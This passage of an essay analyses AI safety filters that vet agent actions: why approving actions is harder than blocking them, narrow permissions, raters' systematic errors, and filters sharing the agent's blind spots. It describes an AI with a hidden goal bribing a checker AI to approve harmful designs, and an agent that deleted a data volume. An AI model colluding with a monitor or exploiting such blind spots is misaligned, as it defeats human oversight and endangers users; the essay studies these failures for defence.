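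A commenter on Wentworth's post answered that a checker can reject doubtful cases. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. A filter does the same when it blocks every action it can't judge. The resulting false positives matter little if the agent can easily find a clearer way to do the same work, but they matter a lot if the useful actions are all hard to assess.

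The response in that discussion was that rejecting doubtful cases may not work against an adversary, who will look for something that seems clearly safe but isn't. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, but only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

The most useful distinction in the discussion, for a filter, is between confirming that a particular flaw exists and confirming that there are none. Let *C* be the set of results that an action might have. The two verdicts require different kinds of evidence:

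- To justify blocking: there is some *c* in *C* that is harmful and likely enough to matter.
- To justify allowing: no such *c* exists anywhere in *C*.

One example is enough to show that an action is harmful, but showing that it is safe requires checking every possible flaw. In the vault, an observer who checks three of the 100 flaws at random has a 3% chance of checking the one the operator used. If an AI assistant names flaw 9, the observer can confirm it with a single check. Assistants can therefore help people block harmful actions. They are less helpful for approving actions, because an assistant that raises no objection may have missed something. Another commenter pointed out that fixing reported flaws one after another never establishes that none are left.

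Designers can make approval easier by restricting what they have to check. As another comment on Wentworth's post explains, most websites don't let users post ordinary web code, because it is hard to verify that the code is harmless. They offer a simpler format in which harmful content is much easier to rule out. Narrow permissions likewise make it easier to rule out harmful actions by an agent.

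*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that for today's coding agents, reliably checking a complex solution has become harder than producing one, partly because any checker is only a stand-in for what the person intended. The paper's checkers provide rewards for training agents, so they have to establish that code does what someone wanted. A filter usually has the narrower task of establishing that an action won't do certain kinds of damage. But a filter that also checks permission has to judge intentions, and Anthropic found most of its classifier's mistakes there.

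### Whether an ordinary grasp of harm is enough

The second part of alignment, the standard of harm, may be less of an obstacle than one would expect from philosophical disputes over its definition. A language model has learned from its training text what people usually regard as harm, without anyone giving it a formula. The tests by Wu and colleagues (2026) are evidence that this is enough for simple cases. Their model often misjudged commands when it saw only the commands themselves, but made almost no mistakes when it also received a report of what each command had done in a sandbox. Its standard of harm presumably didn't change between the two tests, so nearly all of its original errors came from missing facts.

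The harm in those tasks was the loss of a file, which almost anyone would recognise as bad. Models have more trouble judging how much a harm matters, as in Zhao and colleagues' kettle run, and a vague policy could lead SafePred to misjudge an action even when its forecast is accurate. These 2026 results suggest that current models identify familiar harms well but weigh them less reliably against a user's goals. The experimenters chose in advance which outcomes counted as harmful, so the results are not evidence about harms that nobody specified.

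Training on more human verdicts won't necessarily improve the standard a model judges by. Yudkowsky argues that people who rate AI outputs make systematic errors, and that a system that learns their ratings perfectly will learn those errors too. Anthropic's hired testers, for example, approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they received. A filter trained to copy their decisions would approve the same commands, and it would look accurate in any test that treated the testers' decisions as correct.

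### Familiar harms and unfamiliar plans

A filter that protects a company's database needs much less of each part than one that judges a plan no person could have made. As an example of such a plan, Christiano and colleagues describe AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania, where people have no idea whether it will produce tiny drones meant to kill everyone.

| Part of alignment | Filter for familiar harms, such as deleted records | Filter for unfamiliar or large-scale plans, such as the factory |
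|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | What the available commands do and what depends on the data | How the plan works, including facts that people may not know |
| Standard of harm | A short list of results that people agree are bad | A way to judge results that nobody has considered |
| Truthful reporting | Answers that people can compare with what happens in a copy of the system | Answers that people may be unable to check even afterwards |
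| Motivation to act well | None, if it only returns verdicts | None, but a hidden goal would be much more dangerous |

For the database, developers can largely avoid the problem of the vault through ordinary testing. They can delete a volume in a test system, see whether the records are gone, and train the filter on the result rather than on anyone's opinion of what the deletion would do. This works only for effects that the test system reproduces and that appear soon enough to record.

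The standard of harm for the factory may be simpler than the table suggests. Christiano and colleagues argue that, even for very powerful systems, it may be enough to get honest answers to ordinary questions, such as whether people are alive and whether the person on camera is real. If people stay safe and can go on learning, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves. A filter based on this idea would not have to work out what a good future looks like, but it would still need truthful reports, because a powerful system might have many ways to produce a video of healthy people without any real people being involved.

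A filter that relies on ordinary questions could miss some kinds of interference with people's thinking. Suppose someone asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him pick 7. Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer that he picked it at random, because people have no more detailed explanation that this answer would contradict. The filter could therefore miss this interference, even if the machines went on to influence many of his decisions. It could catch the machines if they made him name Paris as the capital of France, because it would then be false to say he gave that answer because he learned it at school. Christiano and colleagues treat the subtler manipulation as a separate problem.

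### When a filter shares the agent's blind spots

A filter is probably easier to align than the agent it checks. It doesn't need good motives, it has only two possible verdicts, and developers can test it on thousands of recorded actions without running any of them. It doesn't have to invent the agent's plans, but it does have to understand them well enough to predict their effects. It may fail to do so if the agent relies on a fact that the filter lacks.

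Developers could close this gap by running the filter on the same model as the agent, but then both would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model recognises 95 of 100 harmful commands. As an agent, it avoids those 95 and proposes only the other five. A filter that used the same model and had the same information would approve all five, even though it would score 95% on a test of all 100. A weaker model that recognised only 80 of the 100, but whose mistakes were independent of the agent's, would on average catch four of the five.

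In practice the overlap is smaller, because an agent may propose an action that its own model would recognise as harmful if asked. After PocketOS's agent deleted the volume, its model wrote that this was far worse than a forced overwrite of code, though it wrote this with hindsight. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, each agent's own model supplied the filter's forecasts, and the filter still raised all four agents' safety scores on digital tasks. Some of that gain probably came from blocking more actions. Still, a separate check by the same model may be worth having, particularly if the filter receives facts that the agent didn't look up.

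A filter with its own goals could also approve harmful actions deliberately. Yudkowsky describes one AI system that designs tiny machines and another that checks the designs. The designer's hidden goal is to make as many staples as possible, while the checker's is to make paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approved its designs. This would work only if the checker could verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks would take more than human-level intelligence.

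Christiano thinks early AI systems will be too messy to reason about each other's code in this way. He also says most realistic proposals don't depend on what the systems want, because developers can keep training until they find a system that raises convincing objections to the other's plans. A filter with no goals would have nothing to gain from such a bargain. But two systems that learned the same error from the same text can fail together without a bargain. The agent will propose a harmful action, predicting that it is safe, the filter won't object, and people will notice only if they know something that both systems got wrong.
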